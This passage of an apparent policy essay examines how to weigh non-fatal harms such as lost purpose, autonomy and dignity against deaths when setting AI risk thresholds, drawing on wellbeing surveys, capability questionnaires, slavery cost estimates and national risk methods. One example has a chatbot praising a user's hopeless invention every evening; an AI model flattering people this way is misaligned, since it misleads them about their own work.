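The Office for National Statistics also asks people how far they feel "the things you do in your life are worthwhile", again from 0 to 10. A former translator with a generous income and a happy family might rate her life an 8 while thinking that nothing she does matters to anyone. In a score for life as a whole, improvements elsewhere can hide that loss. The worthwhile question is closer to purpose because it is about what people do.

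Life-satisfaction and worthwhile scores often move together. HM Treasury reports that teenagers who took part in the National Citizen Service, a summer programme, gained 0.4 points in life satisfaction and 0.5 in the worthwhile score, relative to similar teenagers who did not. That 0.1-point difference is too small to support the idea that the worthwhile question detects much more.

Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener (2014) compared survey answers from 132 countries and found that people in richer countries were more satisfied with their lives but less likely to say their lives had an important purpose or meaning. Religion seemed to explain a good part of the gap, and comparing countries can't show what happens to one country as it gets richer. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that a satisfied population has kept its sense of purpose.

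Measures of momentary happiness can fail to detect a loss of purpose at all. Andreas Knabe and colleagues (2010) found that unemployed Germans were much less satisfied with their lives than employed people, but felt about as good over an average day because they spent more of the day on things they enjoyed.

The worthwhile question can also miss a loss of purpose, because people can be wrong about what they are doing. Someone whose chatbot praises their hopeless invention every evening might score 10. Answers to this question are also harder to compare with deaths, because the Treasury's price and QALY conversion apply only to life satisfaction. A government tracking the effects of AI could publish both scores but should not add them together, because they partly measure the same thing.

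### Where is life no better than not living?

Researchers can compare two non-fatal losses by counting the points and years lost. To compare a loss with a death, they also need to know how many points a year of life is worth. That depends on the neutral point, the score at which living is no better for a person than not living. Dupret and Plant (2026), in *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes*, set out the usual calculation. Without discounting or the grief of survivors, it is:

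value of the years lost to a death = (life satisfaction − neutral point) × years lost

Suppose someone's life satisfaction falls from 7 to 6.3 for a year. The next table shows what share of that year's value they lose at three possible neutral points. The last column gives the number of deaths that would be as bad as a million people suffering this loss, if each person who died lost 40 years at a score of 7. All figures are illustrative.

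| Neutral point | Value of a year at 7 | Share of the year's value lost | Equivalent deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 WELLBYs | 10% | 2,500 |
| 2 | 5 WELLBYs | 14% | 3,500 |
| 5 | 2 WELLBYs | 35% | 8,750 |

The million people lose 700,000 WELLBYs in every row. Raising the neutral point makes their loss look worse only because each death then counts for fewer WELLBYs.

The rationale for a neutral point of 5 is that someone in the middle of the scale is neither satisfied nor dissatisfied. But many people score below 5, and this choice implies that keeping them alive harms them. With a neutral point of 0, no life could be worse than death, not even one of constant agony. A value in between avoids both conclusions, but Dupret and Plant note that it lacks a theoretical justification. They suggest that the answer may depend on what wellbeing is. If wellbeing is happiness, the neutral point should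 be where happiness and unhappiness balance. If it is a person's own judgment of their life, people may be entitled to choose the neutral point themselves.

Survey estimates of where people put it vary widely. The next table applies each of the estimates that Dupret and Plant collected, several of them unpublished, to the same fall from 7 to 6.3.

| What respondents judged | Neutral point | Sample | Share of the year's value lost |
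|---|---|---|---|
| When life is worse than dying | 0.56 | 70, Ghana and Kenya | 11% |
| When life is no longer worth living | 1.26 | 79, UK | 12% |
| Time trade-offs | 2.00 | 75, UK | 14% |
| Policies that save people from dying | 2.39 | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK | 15% |
| When they would rather be alive than dead | 2.49 | 35, probably UK | 16% |
| Policies that save people from non-existence | 2.54 | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK | 16% |
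| Where satisfaction and dissatisfaction balance | 5.30 | 128, UK | 41% |
| The minimum acceptable for an extra year of life | 6.05 | 101, probably UK | 74% |

Dupret and Plant give an average of 2.82, but this combines answers to different questions. A person can be more dissatisfied than satisfied and still very much want to live. The six lowest estimates come from questions about death, non-existence or whether life is worth living, which are more relevant to a comparison with deaths. With these estimates, the loss is between 11% and 16% of a year's value, a much narrower range than in the full table.

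These six could all be too low. Some respondents may think it wrong to call a life not worth living unless it is truly miserable, and others may imagine a low score as temporary. HM Treasury, by contrast, mentions the survey result of 2 but assumes 1, partly because far more people report a score of 2 or lower than take their own lives. That is weak evidence, since people in despair may stay alive for their children or because they hope things will improve.

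Any neutral point also recreates the QALY's unfairness, because a lost year counts for less when the person who loses it is less satisfied with life. If the neutral point is 2, a lost year counts for 5 WELLBYs for a person at 7 but only 3 for a person at 5. A regulator could avoid this by adopting an equal-value rule like the evLYG's.

### Do people use the scale in the same way?

One person may give a score of 7 to a life that another would give a 6. Winkelmann and Winkelmann dealt with this by tracking changes in the same men's scores over time, which works if each man uses the scale the same way every year. If someone always scores a point too high, the extra point cancels out when researchers subtract one year's score from the next.

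Subtracting one score from another doesn't help if a point represents a larger change for some people than for others. Suppose Anna only uses scores between 5 and 9, while Ben uses the whole scale. The same loss might lower Anna's score by half a point and Ben's by a full point. In a large survey, this matters little if people like Anna and Ben are equally likely to suffer the loss, because the differences average out. It matters more when researchers compare countries or occupations where people use the scale differently. The neutral point is especially sensitive to these differences because it depends on the actual scores as well as on changes in them.

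Researchers can test for such differences by asking everyone to rate the same imaginary person. If one group consistently gives that person a higher score, it probably uses the scale more generously. The Happier Lives Institute, which published Dupret and Plant's review, tried this and several other tests in a pilot survey. Its paper *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?* cites a 2020 review in which Plant tentatively concluded that people's scores are comparable and that each step on the scale represents roughly the same amount of wellbeing. The institute describes the evidence as limited, so relying on changes within a country would be safer than relying on differences between countries.

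### What if everyone's standards fall?

Life-satisfaction scores could also miss a loss that affects a whole society. If AI took away most people's sense of purpose over thirty years, they might start comparing themselves with neighbours who had lost just as much, and their scores could return to 7 even if their lives had not improved. The opening remarks to the English edition of *Marienthal* (2017) describe a similar cycle, in which people with fewer opportunities came to want less and then stopped using the opportunities they still had.

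Some evidence suggests that people's standards respond to other people's circumstances. Using British panel data, Andrew Clark (2003) found that unemployment hurt people less when more of those around them were also out of work. They may really have been better off, because unemployed people face less shame where unemployment is common. But they could also have come to expect less from life, and we can't tell which from a satisfaction score.

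Life-satisfaction scores do fall in response to some society-wide changes. HM Treasury notes that changes in national income, unemployment and inflation have major effects on happiness, which would be hard to explain if people judged their lives only against their neighbours'. However, people living through a recession can remember the years before it, while someone born after a gradual loss of purpose would have no memory of life before the loss.

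Life-satisfaction surveys are therefore much better at detecting a loss of purpose after a sudden wave of displacement than during a slow change over a generation. To track slow change, a statistics office could ask people to rate the same imaginary cases every year and check whether their standards had shifted. It could also record what people do with their days, as the Marienthal researchers did when they counted watches.

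## Can autonomy and dignity be given numerical weights?

Life-satisfaction scores miss any loss of autonomy or dignity that leaves people content. A few questionnaires used in health economics measure autonomy, control or dignity as goods in their own right, and researchers have used surveys of the public to give these goods numerical weights.

Several of the questionnaires draw on the capability approach of the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, who argued that we should judge how well people are doing partly by what they are able to do and be. Someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but only the person fasting could have chosen to eat.

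### Independence in ICECAP-A

ICECAP-A is a British questionnaire for adults with five items: stability, attachment (love, friendship and support), autonomy, achievement and enjoyment. Each item has four levels. For autonomy, the best level is "I am able to be completely independent", followed by being independent in many things, in a few things, or not at all.

In *Scoring the Icecap-A Capability Instrument. Estimation of a UK General Population Tariff*, Flynn, Huynh and colleagues (2013) obtained the weights using best–worst scaling. Interviewers showed 413 British adults 16 imaginary lives, each described by one level of every item. A life might combine complete independence with very little love or friendship. Respondents picked the best and worst things about each life. Levels that people often picked as best received high weights, and levels they often picked as worst received low ones.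 The researchers then rescaled the results so that a life at the top level on every item scores 1 and one at the bottom level on every item scores 0.

Complete independence contributes 0.188 to the score and no independence contributes 0.006, so losing all independence lowers the score by 0.182, or about 18% of the scale. Most of this loss comes at the lower levels, since going from complete independence to independence in many things lowers the score by only 0.032. Completely losing achievement, the item closest to purpose, lowers it by 0.160.

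These averages don't show how much respondents disagreed. Flynn and colleagues used a statistical model to divide the respondents into two groups of similar size. The model estimates that autonomy accounts for about 14% of the scale in the group that cared most about attachment and about 22% in the group that cared most about stability.

The weights also depend on which other items are in the questionnaire. The five items' weights must sum to 1, so adding a sixth item would probably reduce the weight for autonomy even if people cared about it just as much. The score is a sum across items, so someone with no independence at all but the top level on every other item scores 0.818, which is, oddly, slightly above the British adult average of 0.810 just before the COVID-19 pandemic. Flynn and colleagues' method could not test whether losing independence makes the other goods worth less.

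The pandemic figure comes from *Estimating loss in capability wellbeing in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Mitchell, Morton and colleagues, 2022), which shows that researchers can use such weights to measure a loss across a whole country. In early 2021, 1,017 British adults completed ICECAP-A for their current lives and, from memory, for February and April 2020. The average score fell by 0.100 in the first lockdown. Multiplying this by 52.9 million adults and dividing by 12 gives about 441,000 years of full capability lost per month. The estimate relies on people's memories, and it can't separate the effects of the restrictions from those of the disease.

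ICECAP-A's autonomy item is too narrow for measuring AI's effects. *Assessing the validity of the ICECAP-A capability measure for adults with depression* traces the item to people's desire to be their own person and not a liability to others. Someone who lives alone and earns a salary could truthfully choose the top level even if they took all their opinions from a chatbot.

### Control and dignity in ASCOT

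The Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit (ASCOT) measures how well services such as home care meet people's needs. It covers eight areas of life, including control over daily life and dignity. For control, the levels run from "I have as much control over my daily life as I want" to "I have no control over my daily life". The dignity item measures whether the way people are helped and treated affects how they think and feel about themselves. Its levels run from making them feel better about themselves to completely undermining them.

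Netten, Burge and colleagues (2012), in *Outcomes of social care for adults*, also used best–worst scaling, with 1,000 members of the public. They separately surveyed 458 people who used equipment services and found no substantive differences between the two groups' preferences. This partly answers the worry about healthy people judging lives they have never lived, although most people who use such equipment still have considerable control over their daily lives.

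Control had both the highest weight of any level in the questionnaire and the lowest. The published English weights give it 1 at the best level and 0 at the worst, while dignity runs from 0.847 to 0.263. A formula converts the total into a score for a year of life:

score = 0.203 × (sum of the eight weights) − 0.466

A person at the best level in all eight areas has a total of 7.215, which gives a score of 1. A person at the worst level in every area has a total of 1.455, which gives a score of −0.171. On this scale, losing all control lowers the score by 0.203, and going from the best to the worst level of dignity lowers it by 0.119. The dignity figure somewhat overstates the harm of degrading treatment, because someone whose care has no effect on how they see themselves is already below the best level.

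### Control in EQ-HWB

The EQ-HWB (EQ Health and Wellbeing) comes from the organization behind the EQ-5D. It was designed to cover social care and the lives of carers as well as health. Both the full 25-item version and the nine-item short version include an item on control. Respondents report how often in the past seven days they felt they had no control over their daily lives, from "none of the time" to "most or all of the time".

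The EQ-HWB-9's weights are the least settled of the three. They come from a pilot survey of roughly 500 people in the UK, which combined time trade-offs, in which people say how many years of life they would give up to avoid a condition, with choices between pairs of imaginary lives. Researchers still use these pilot weights, even for carers in Australia and Canada, as in *Are the EQ-5D-5L and EQ-HWB-9 valid instruments for measuring informal carer outcomes* (2026). *Exploration of visual analogue scale versions with the EQ-HWB-9 to measure health* (2026) describes the questionnaire as experimental. Basing a risk threshold on its weight for control would be premature.

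The seven-day period also limits what the item can detect. It suits a patient whose week depends on when a nurse arrives, but a citizen whose government no longer responds to voters might go for months without feeling any lack of control over daily life.

### Where is death on these scales?

A score of 0 on ICECAP-A means "no capability", which Flynn and colleagues deliberately did not equate with death. They point out that a dead person has no capability, but that a living person with no capability is not necessarily as badly off as a dead one. They wanted to identify people in great need, which doesn't require comparing quality of life with length of life.

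A risk threshold that counts deaths does require that comparison. Suppose that death scores 0, a year of full capability scores 1, and a year with no capability scores d. Any loss on ICECAP-A must then be multiplied by (1 − d) to put it on the new scale. If a million people lose all their independence for a year, and each death takes away 40 years of full capability, the loss is equivalent to:

- about 4,500 deaths if a life with no capability is exactly as bad as death (d = 0)
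- about 2,300 deaths if it is half as good as a full life (d = 0.5)
- about 6,800 deaths if it is much worse than death (d = −0.5)

ICECAP-A does not estimate d. Researchers sometimes assume it is 0 by counting each death as a loss of all capability, but this implies that killing a person who has no capability does them no harm. *Happy with Your Capabilities*, which derives ICECAP weights from people's wellbeing instead of their choices, also does not establish where death falls on the scale.

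Flynn and colleagues consider it unsound to add "being dead" to the states that people compare, as Ock and colleagues did for illnesses in South Korea. Flynn and colleagues' method, like the paired comparisons behind disability weights, needs some disagreement among respondents to estimate the distances between states. If a respondent would always choose to live, however bad the life, their answers can't be used to estimate how far that life is from death.

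Netten and colleagues used time trade-offs instead. A subsample of 126 people valued 64 of the states described by ASCOT, and the results had a roughly linear relationship with the best–worst scores. Netten and colleagues used this relationship to derive the formula above, in which 0 means being dead. Some states scored below 0, although no survey respondent was living in one. *Japanese preference weights of the Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit for Carers* applies the same two methods to a version of ASCOT for people who look after a relative or friend. The worst state scored 0.02 in Japan, compared with −0.001 using British weights.

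Flynn and colleagues instead prefer to include length of life in the choices themselves. A respondent might choose between ten years with little independence and seven years with complete independence. The researchers could then jointly estimate the values of independence and extra years of life.

Sweden has a capability scale that places death at 0 and also covers political freedom. Its six items are health, social relations, finances and housing, occupation, security, and political and civil rights. For *Eliciting a value set for the Swedish Capability-Adjusted Life Years instrument (CALY-SWE)*, Meili, Mulhern and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,697 people online. Respondents made time trade-offs and chose between pairs of lives.

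The next table compares the weights. Its first two number columns show how much an item's best and worst levels add to a person's score.

| Item | Best level | Worst level | Loss from best to worst | Meaning of a total score of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy (ICECAP-A, UK) | 0.188 | 0.006 | 0.182 | No capability |
| Control over daily life (ASCOT, England) | 0.203 | 0 | 0.203 | Being dead |
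| Dignity (ASCOT, England) | 0.172 | 0.053 | 0.119 | Being dead |
| Control over daily life (ASCOT for carers, Japan) | 0.147 | 0.009 | 0.138 | Being dead |
| Political and civil rights (CALY-SWE, Sweden) | 0.086 | 0 | 0.086 | Being dead |

A modeller can use the Swedish weights to compare a loss of political freedom with deaths. If ten million people lost all their political and civil rights for a year, they would lose 860,000 years of full capability, equivalent to 21,500 deaths that each took away 40 such years.

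The anchor behind this figure is not very reliable. Respondents could not score any life below 0.1, and about a quarter of their answers about ordinary states were at that limit. Many of these people might otherwise have gone lower. Adjusting for the limits reduced the worst state's score from 0.216 to 0.114. Meili and colleagues also discarded the time trade-offs of the 20% of participants with the most inconsistent answers, and had to stretch the scale because their model scored the best possible life at only about 0.6.

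They also raise a moral doubt about anchoring. They suggest that comparing severe illness with death makes sense because one naturally leads to the other, but that death may not be an acceptable comparison for a life with very little freedom. Avoiding the comparison creates another problem, because a scale with "no capability" at 0 treats years lived in the worst state as worth nothing. Any threshold that includes both deaths and lost freedom requires some comparison between them, and it is better to ask people about it openly than to hide an assumption in the arithmetic.

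### What does slavery cost?

Slavery is about as complete a loss of autonomy as a person can suffer, so it is a good test of whether official methods can measure such a loss. *The economic and social costs of modern slavery* (Reed, Roe et al., 2018), published by the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, estimated the cost at £328,720 per victim, and between £3.3 billion and £4.3 billion for the country in a year. Homicide was the only crime with a higher unit cost, at £3.2 million.

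Physical and emotional harm made up £271,190 of the average. The researchers calculated it with this formula:

cost = likelihood of the harm × reduction in quality of life × duration in years × value of a healthy year

They valued a healthy year at about £70,000 and took most of the reductions in quality of life from the 2013 disability weights. They interviewed four police officers and seventeen support workers about what victims typically suffer, but did not interview victims, partly because asking about traumatic experiences raised ethical concerns.

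The calculation for bruises shows how the formula works. In a typical nine-month case of sexual exploitation, a victim suffers an estimated 117 minor bruises. Each lasts 10.5 days and reduces quality of life by 2.6%. The total loss is 8.7% of a healthy year, or about £6,000.

Loss of liberty has no line in the calculation. Its psychological effects stand in for it:

| Emotional harm | Reduction in quality of life | Assumed recovery period |
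|---|---|---|
| Depression | 39.6% | 5 years |
| Anxiety | 13.3% | 3 years |
| Fear | 3.0% | 1.25 years |

In all three kinds of exploitation the report covers, the typical victim was certain to suffer all of these harms, both during exploitation and during recovery. Some victims also became dependent on alcohol or drugs. For labour exploitation, emotional harms account for £256,940 of the £318,810 total. The estimate for a man held for nine months and forced to work would fall by about four-fifths if he avoided these conditions.

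A second part of the calculation comes a little closer to valuing liberty. Reed and colleagues valued the time victims would otherwise have spent outside work at £5.54 an hour, a figure transport planners use for travel time. At that rate, a full day of captivity is valued at £133. This treats an hour under someone else's control as equal to an hour in a traffic jam, even though the two differ.

The researchers acknowledge that their method cannot capture areas of life such as "freedom, autonomy and relationships", and give this as one reason to think the total is too low.

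An ASCOT weight would supply the missing number. Losing all control over daily life for nine months counts as a loss of 0.203 × 0.75, or about 0.15 of a year. At £70,000 a year, that adds roughly £10,700 to the cost of labour exploitation, an increase of only 3%. This small increase doesn't show that slaves lose little by being unfree, because a weight measures the loss that survey respondents had in mind. These respondents were thinking about social care, where having no control might mean that a care worker decides when you get up, not about an owner who threatens your family. The weight should not be transferred to a much worse loss without a new survey.

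### Contented people with little freedom

The Home Office method would miss a victim who felt fine, as would many questionnaires. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed the fable of a fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox no longer wants the grapes, so it feels no frustration, but it still can't have them. Elster distinguished this from deliberately changing one's desires, as someone might by training themselves to enjoy a cheaper hobby. The fox's preference changes without its noticing, and only because the grapes are out of reach.

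Sen applied a similar idea to poverty. People who have long been deprived may learn to want little and take pleasure in small mercies, so a measure of happiness can make their deprivation look mild. In a 1944 health survey near Calcutta that he cited, nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but fewer than 3% of the widows did, although widows were among the most neglected people in Indian society. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum wrote about Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed for years with an abusive husband. She disliked the abuse but had seen it as part of a woman's lot.

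Manipulation creates a slightly different problem. Elster's fox stops wanting an option after losing it, but a manipulator changes which option a voter wants without taking any away. A capability questionnaire might then record no loss, because the voter can still vote for anyone.

The wording of an item affects how easily adaptation can hide a loss. ASCOT's top level for control is having as much "as I want", so a person can reach it by gaining control or by wanting less of it. ICECAP-A's "completely independent" doesn't refer to the respondent's desires, but people may still judge their independence by the standards of those around them.

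People's ratings of their own autonomy may not reflect even a severe restriction on their freedom. In Mitchell and colleagues' pandemic survey, these ratings had returned by February 2021 to the level people remembered from before the pandemic, although Britain's restrictions were stricter than in April 2020 (88 on a 100-point index, compared with 80). People may have got used to the restrictions, or they may have taken "independent" to mean managing without help, which a lockdown need not prevent.

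One partial solution is to ask about options and feelings separately. *Measurement invariance and adapted preferences* describes a questionnaire called WeRFree, with five items on the options people think they have, six on how they judge their lives and four on their emotions. A person who reports few options but great satisfaction would stand out. That person might be a contented monk or a frightened wife, so the pattern calls for a closer look but doesn't prove harm. The method also fails if people no longer realize they lack an option.

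### Who may overrule a contented person?

If researchers decide that contented people are worse off than they say, they risk paternalism. A woman who chooses a strict religious life may have thought about freedom more carefully than the economist who gives her a low score. The same reasoning could be used to dismiss disabled people who say their lives are good, which Elizabeth Barnes considers an injustice. *Towards capability-adjusted life years in public health and social welfare*, by the designers of the Swedish scale, concedes that its approach is "rather paternalistic" because it relies mainly on "fair-minded people" to decide which capabilities matter.

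Nussbaum answered that governments should protect people's capabilities without requiring anyone to use them. On this view, the religious woman has lost nothing as long as she could realistically leave. A person who lets a chatbot plan their days has also lost nothing if they can still plan for themselves and know they can. This approach respects people's choices much better than scoring how they live, but someone still has to decide what counts as a realistic opportunity to leave.

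Researchers also need stronger evidence to overrule people's own judgment when doing so forces them to live differently. Holding back a product that millions of people say they enjoy does this, at least in a small way, while recording a loss in a national survey does not. A researcher's belief that the users ought to be unhappy is therefore not enough evidence for holding the product back.

Objective indicators can reduce the dispute. An inspector looking for forced labour can check whether workers hold their own passports, receive their wages and can leave the site, without asking whether they feel free. To measure dependence on AI, researchers could test whether people notice when an assistant gives them bad advice, or whether they can still do a task without the assistant. They could also check whether a person who disagrees with an automated decision can get a human to change it.

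Somebody has to choose these indicators, and behaviour can be ambiguous. A patient who accepts 95% of a medical system's recommendations may be obedient or may have good reason to trust it. A better test is whether the patient rejects the recommendations that are wrong. Objective indicators also do not show how bad a loss is. A regulator who knows that a worker has no passport still does not know how many such cases are as bad as one death.

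A reasonable compromise is to measure a person's level of autonomy with objective tests and to use public surveys to set the weight of each level. A victim who is content would then still count as having lost autonomy. Where a person's own report disagrees with the objective test, the regulator should see both.

### Does dignity have a price?

Some people would reject any weight for dignity, however well researchers measured it. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant wrote that "everything has either a price or a dignity". Unlike something with a price, something with dignity has no equivalent that could replace it. Kant thought human beings have dignity because they can govern themselves by moral law. His view rules out exchange rates like the one on the ASCOT scale, where about eight years of the most degrading care are equivalent to one lost year of life.

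The usual reply is that a weight for setting priorities is not a price. A council with money for only one more service may have to choose between training staff to treat residents with respect and making homes safer. Using a weight to make that choice doesn't mean anyone may buy the right to humiliate a resident. The council can't avoid the comparison by refusing to use a weight, because it will still spend the money on something. Dignity may then receive an implicit weight of zero, as it does in most definitions of severe harm from AI.

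Kant's objection that people have no equivalent would also apply to deaths. It would mean that a regulator should not treat 50 deaths as comparable to $1 billion of property damage, or use the value of a statistical life to decide where to build a crash barrier. Someone who accepts those practices needs a separate reason to refuse to give dignity a numerical weight.

The reply works best when every option helps people and the only question is whom to help first. It is weaker when the weight would justify harming people. Suppose a company calculates that its image generator will degrade 100,000 women but give a billion users a few minutes of pleasure, and releases it because the total is positive. The company has treated the women's standing as something it can trade for other people's enjoyment, which is much closer to putting a price on it. Many people would say the women have rights that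 limit such trades, whatever the totals. A weight can still help a regulator compare two such harms, or decide which to investigate first, without making either permissible.

### Felt dignity and equal status

Netten and colleagues added dignity to ASCOT to reflect how care affects a person's "sense of significance". This felt dignity can rise or fall from one week to the next. Kant meant a status that every person has, and a low survey score does not mean that someone has less of it. A prisoner who feels worthless because guards humiliate him every day still has the same status as the guards, and they wrong him by treating him as if he did not.

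How dignified people feel doesn't always match how well they are treated, and the mismatch can go either way. In testing, Netten and colleagues found that some people had trouble accepting that they needed help. They might feel undignified even when their carers treated them with perfect respect. ASCOT therefore has a second, unscored dignity item about needing help, so that researchers can separate this feeling from the effects of carers' behaviour.

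Surveys can also miss violations of dignity. A woman may never find out that strangers used Grok to undress her in a photograph. Her felt dignity would be unchanged, but the people who made and shared the image still treated her as less than an equal. A person with advanced dementia might be unable to report degrading treatment even if it happened every day. Netten and colleagues recommend further work on assessing people with cognitive impairments who live at home.

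A measure of lost dignity therefore needs two kinds of evidence. Surveys can show how many people feel degraded and how badly, and weights like ASCOT's can put that part of the harm on a common scale. Researchers also have to count degrading acts and the people subjected to them, whether or not the victims know what was done. Regulators could limit such acts directly, much as they limit the number of defective products, without deciding what fraction of a death each one represents.

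## How do existing severity scales rank deaths beside intangible harms?

Railways and civil protection agencies have compared deaths with other harms for decades, usually with rougher numbers than health economists get from surveys. British railways add weighted injuries to deaths. The Netherlands rates different kinds of harm on the same set of levels, and Switzerland converts them into money. Severity scales for AI mostly resemble the Dutch method.

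### Shock and trauma on British railways

Britain's railways measure harm in fatalities and weighted injuries (FWI). A death counts as 1 and every injury as a fraction of a death. The current weights, which the industry body RSSB publishes, also cover people who suffer shock or trauma without physical injury.

| Harm | Cases equal to one death | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Specified injury to a worker, such as a broken leg | 8 | 0.125 |
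| Injury that sends a passenger or bystander straight to hospital | 40 | 0.025 |
| Injury that keeps a worker off normal duties for more than seven days | 100 | 0.01 |
| Shock or trauma that keeps a worker off normal duties for more than seven days | 100 | 0.01 |
| Any other physical injury | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Any other shock or trauma | 1,000 | 0.001 |

Suppose that in one year two people die, 80 passengers go to hospital, 300 workers miss more than a week of work because of shock, and another 2,000 people suffer other kinds of shock. The total is 2 + 2 + 3 + 2 = 9, and people with no physical injury account for more than half of it.

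Rail companies use the total to decide what to spend on safety. They multiply the expected reduction in harm by an official value for preventing one death, then compare the result with the cost, as RSSB explains in its guide to risk management. The regulator, ORR, also uses the index to track actual harm, most recently in its *Annual report of health and safety on Britain's railways 2024 to 2025*.

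The weights changed in January 2021, mainly to match the categories in Britain's rules for reporting accidents, according to RSSB's *Evaluating Safety through Fatalities Weighted Injuries* (2021). Under the old weights, shock from witnessing a death or a train accident counted as 0.005 of a death for anyone, and shock from other causes, including verbal assault, counted as 0.001. The new weights depend on whether an employee misses work. A driver who sees someone die and stays off work for eight days now counts as 0.01. A passenger who sees the same death counts as 0.001, even if they can't work for a year. The new categories are easier to apply because employers know when their staff are absent, but there is no reason to think the passenger suffers less.

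The European Union's railway measure, ERA's *Fatalities and weighted serious injuries (FWSIs)*, excludes shock. It counts a serious injury as a tenth of a death and counts nothing milder. So even within the rail industry, a traumatised witness can count as a hundredth of a death, a thousandth of a death or nothing.

### Democracy and deaths in the Dutch risk assessment

The Dutch government has to compare threats that have much less in common than railway accidents do. ANV, a national network of analysts, assesses what could disrupt Dutch society and published its findings in the *National Risk Assessment of the Kingdom of the Netherlands 2022* (2023). According to the website of RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, the current method has 18 impact criteria grouped under six national security interests. One criterion is fatalities, and others include economic costs, disruption of daily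 life, lasting damage to nature and "violation of the democratic constitutional system".

Analysts rate a threat on each criterion separately, using five levels from limited to catastrophic, so a threat that kills nobody can still be rated catastrophic on another criterion. In early editions of the method, the level for deaths rose with each tenfold increase, from fewer than ten deaths at the lowest level to more than 10,000 at the highest. The level for harm to the democratic system depended on how much of the system a threat damaged and for how long.

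This means analysts don't have to say how many deaths are as bad as a suspended election. They only have to judge whether the damage to democracy is serious, very serious or catastrophic. But whoever wrote the level definitions still chose how the harms compare, and readers can see that choice in which death tolls and which kinds of damage to democracy share a level.

The levels also don't produce an overall ranking by themselves. If one threat is rated catastrophic for democracy but limited for deaths, and another is rated the reverse, someone has to decide which criterion matters more. The method's original designers combined the criteria using several sets of weights and tested how much the ranking depended on the weights. This is a sensible way to handle disagreement about values, because a threat that ranks near the top under every set of weights deserves attention regardless of which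 set is right.

The Dutch criteria nearly cover a collective loss of autonomy, since people who lose their democratic institutions lose control over how they are governed. The criteria fit private losses of autonomy less well, because a population could let chatbots make its personal decisions and still keep its constitution intact.

### The price of lost trust in Switzerland

The Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection's *National Risk Analysis Methodology* (2026) puts a price on every kind of damage. Its twelve indicators include deaths, damaged ecosystems, interrupted supplies and loss of public confidence in government. Groups of 6 to 25 experts estimate the damage from one major scenario for each hazard, such as an earthquake or a power shortage. For most indicators, the experts first write down their own estimates so that they don't influence each other. They then discuss the highest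 and lowest figures and try to agree. The office multiplies each kind of damage by its price and adds up the results.

| Damage | Price in Swiss francs | Amount equal to one death |
|---|---|---|
| One death | 7.4 million | 1 |
| One life-threatening injury or illness | 500,000 | about 15 |
| One serious injury or illness | 50,000 | about 150 |
| One minor injury or illness | 1,500 | about 4,900 |
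| One person without an essential supply for a day | 500 | 14,800 |
| One person affected by disrupted public order for a day | 500 | 14,800 |
| One person who needs evacuation, shelter or other care for a day | 250 | 29,600 |

These prices are meant to show roughly what society would pay to avoid one more unit of each kind of damage. Some of them look odd beside each other. A death is priced the same as 14,800 days of disrupted public order, or about 40 years, so a day of disorder counts about as much as a day of life lost by someone with 40 years left. On the ASCOT scale used in social care, even a day with no control over daily life counts as losing only about a fifth of a day of life.

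Mental illness, by contrast, seems to get too little weight. The Swiss method grades illnesses by how much medical care they need, so it would probably count depression that a doctor treats outside hospital as minor. About 4,900 such cases would equal one death. With the disability weight for moderate depression, about 100 cases lasting a year equal one death that takes away 40 years of life.

Four indicators have no natural unit: violated territory, lost cultural heritage, damage to the country's reputation and loss of confidence in government. Experts assign each to a class based on its significance or intensity and, except for heritage, its duration. Each class has a value in francs, taken from the classes for property damage. For example, a class 5 loss of confidence adds about 2.7 billion francs to the total, as much as about 370 deaths.

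The franc figure for lost confidence comes from a judgment about levels, much like the Dutch one, not from what anyone would pay to prevent the loss. The levels don't match exactly, because the class boundaries value a death at 5 million francs, but the final total adds another 2.4 million per death for lost labour and consumer spending. A typical class 5 death toll of 550 therefore adds about 4.1 billion francs to the total, 50% more than a class 5 loss of confidence.

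The Federal Office for Civil Protection based its choice of indicators partly on what the Swiss constitution protects. Article 7 protects human dignity, but none of the twelve indicators is tied to it.

### Tangible and intangible harms from AI

Several AI severity scales build on a framework that Mia Hoffmann and Heather Frase published in 2023 for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Hoffmann and Frase distinguished tangible harms, which an observer can verify, from intangible ones. The tangible harms are physical injury, financial loss, and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment. The intangible harms are toxic content, unequal treatment, and violations of human rights, democratic norms or privacy.

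Researchers at MIT added five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* now uses them to rate reported incidents in each of 13 categories. Ten categories come from CSET, and the other three are psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's ability to know what is true), and child sexual exploitation and abuse. The three new categories help with non-fatal harms because distress and false beliefs no longer have to be classified under headings such as privacy or toxic content.

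A language model reads the reports of each incident and assigns the levels. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, its ratings match expert consensus about as closely as two experts' ratings match each other. But the reports are voluntary, and "negligible" includes incidents for which nobody reported that type of harm, so a low score for psychological harm may only mean that no journalist asked the victims about it.

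The tracker also rates incidents one at a time, so by its own account it misses diffuse harms that build up across many events, such as labour displacement. If a thousand companies each replaced three translators with AI, there might be no incident to report at any of them. Defining the severity levels better would not solve this, because the harm would not be recorded in the database.

### What 272 experts expected by 2030

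Saeri and colleagues used a similar scale to ask experts about harms that haven't happened yet. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them.

The experts considered 24 risks over the following five years, but each rated only the ones they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity. They did this once assuming that companies and governments would continue as usual, and again assuming that companies and governments would take pragmatic, cost-effective measures.

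The levels covered ten kinds of harm. The next table shortens the definitions for three of them.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | No injuries or minor ones | Under $10,000 | No violations or minor ones |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns |
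| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression, weakened institutions |
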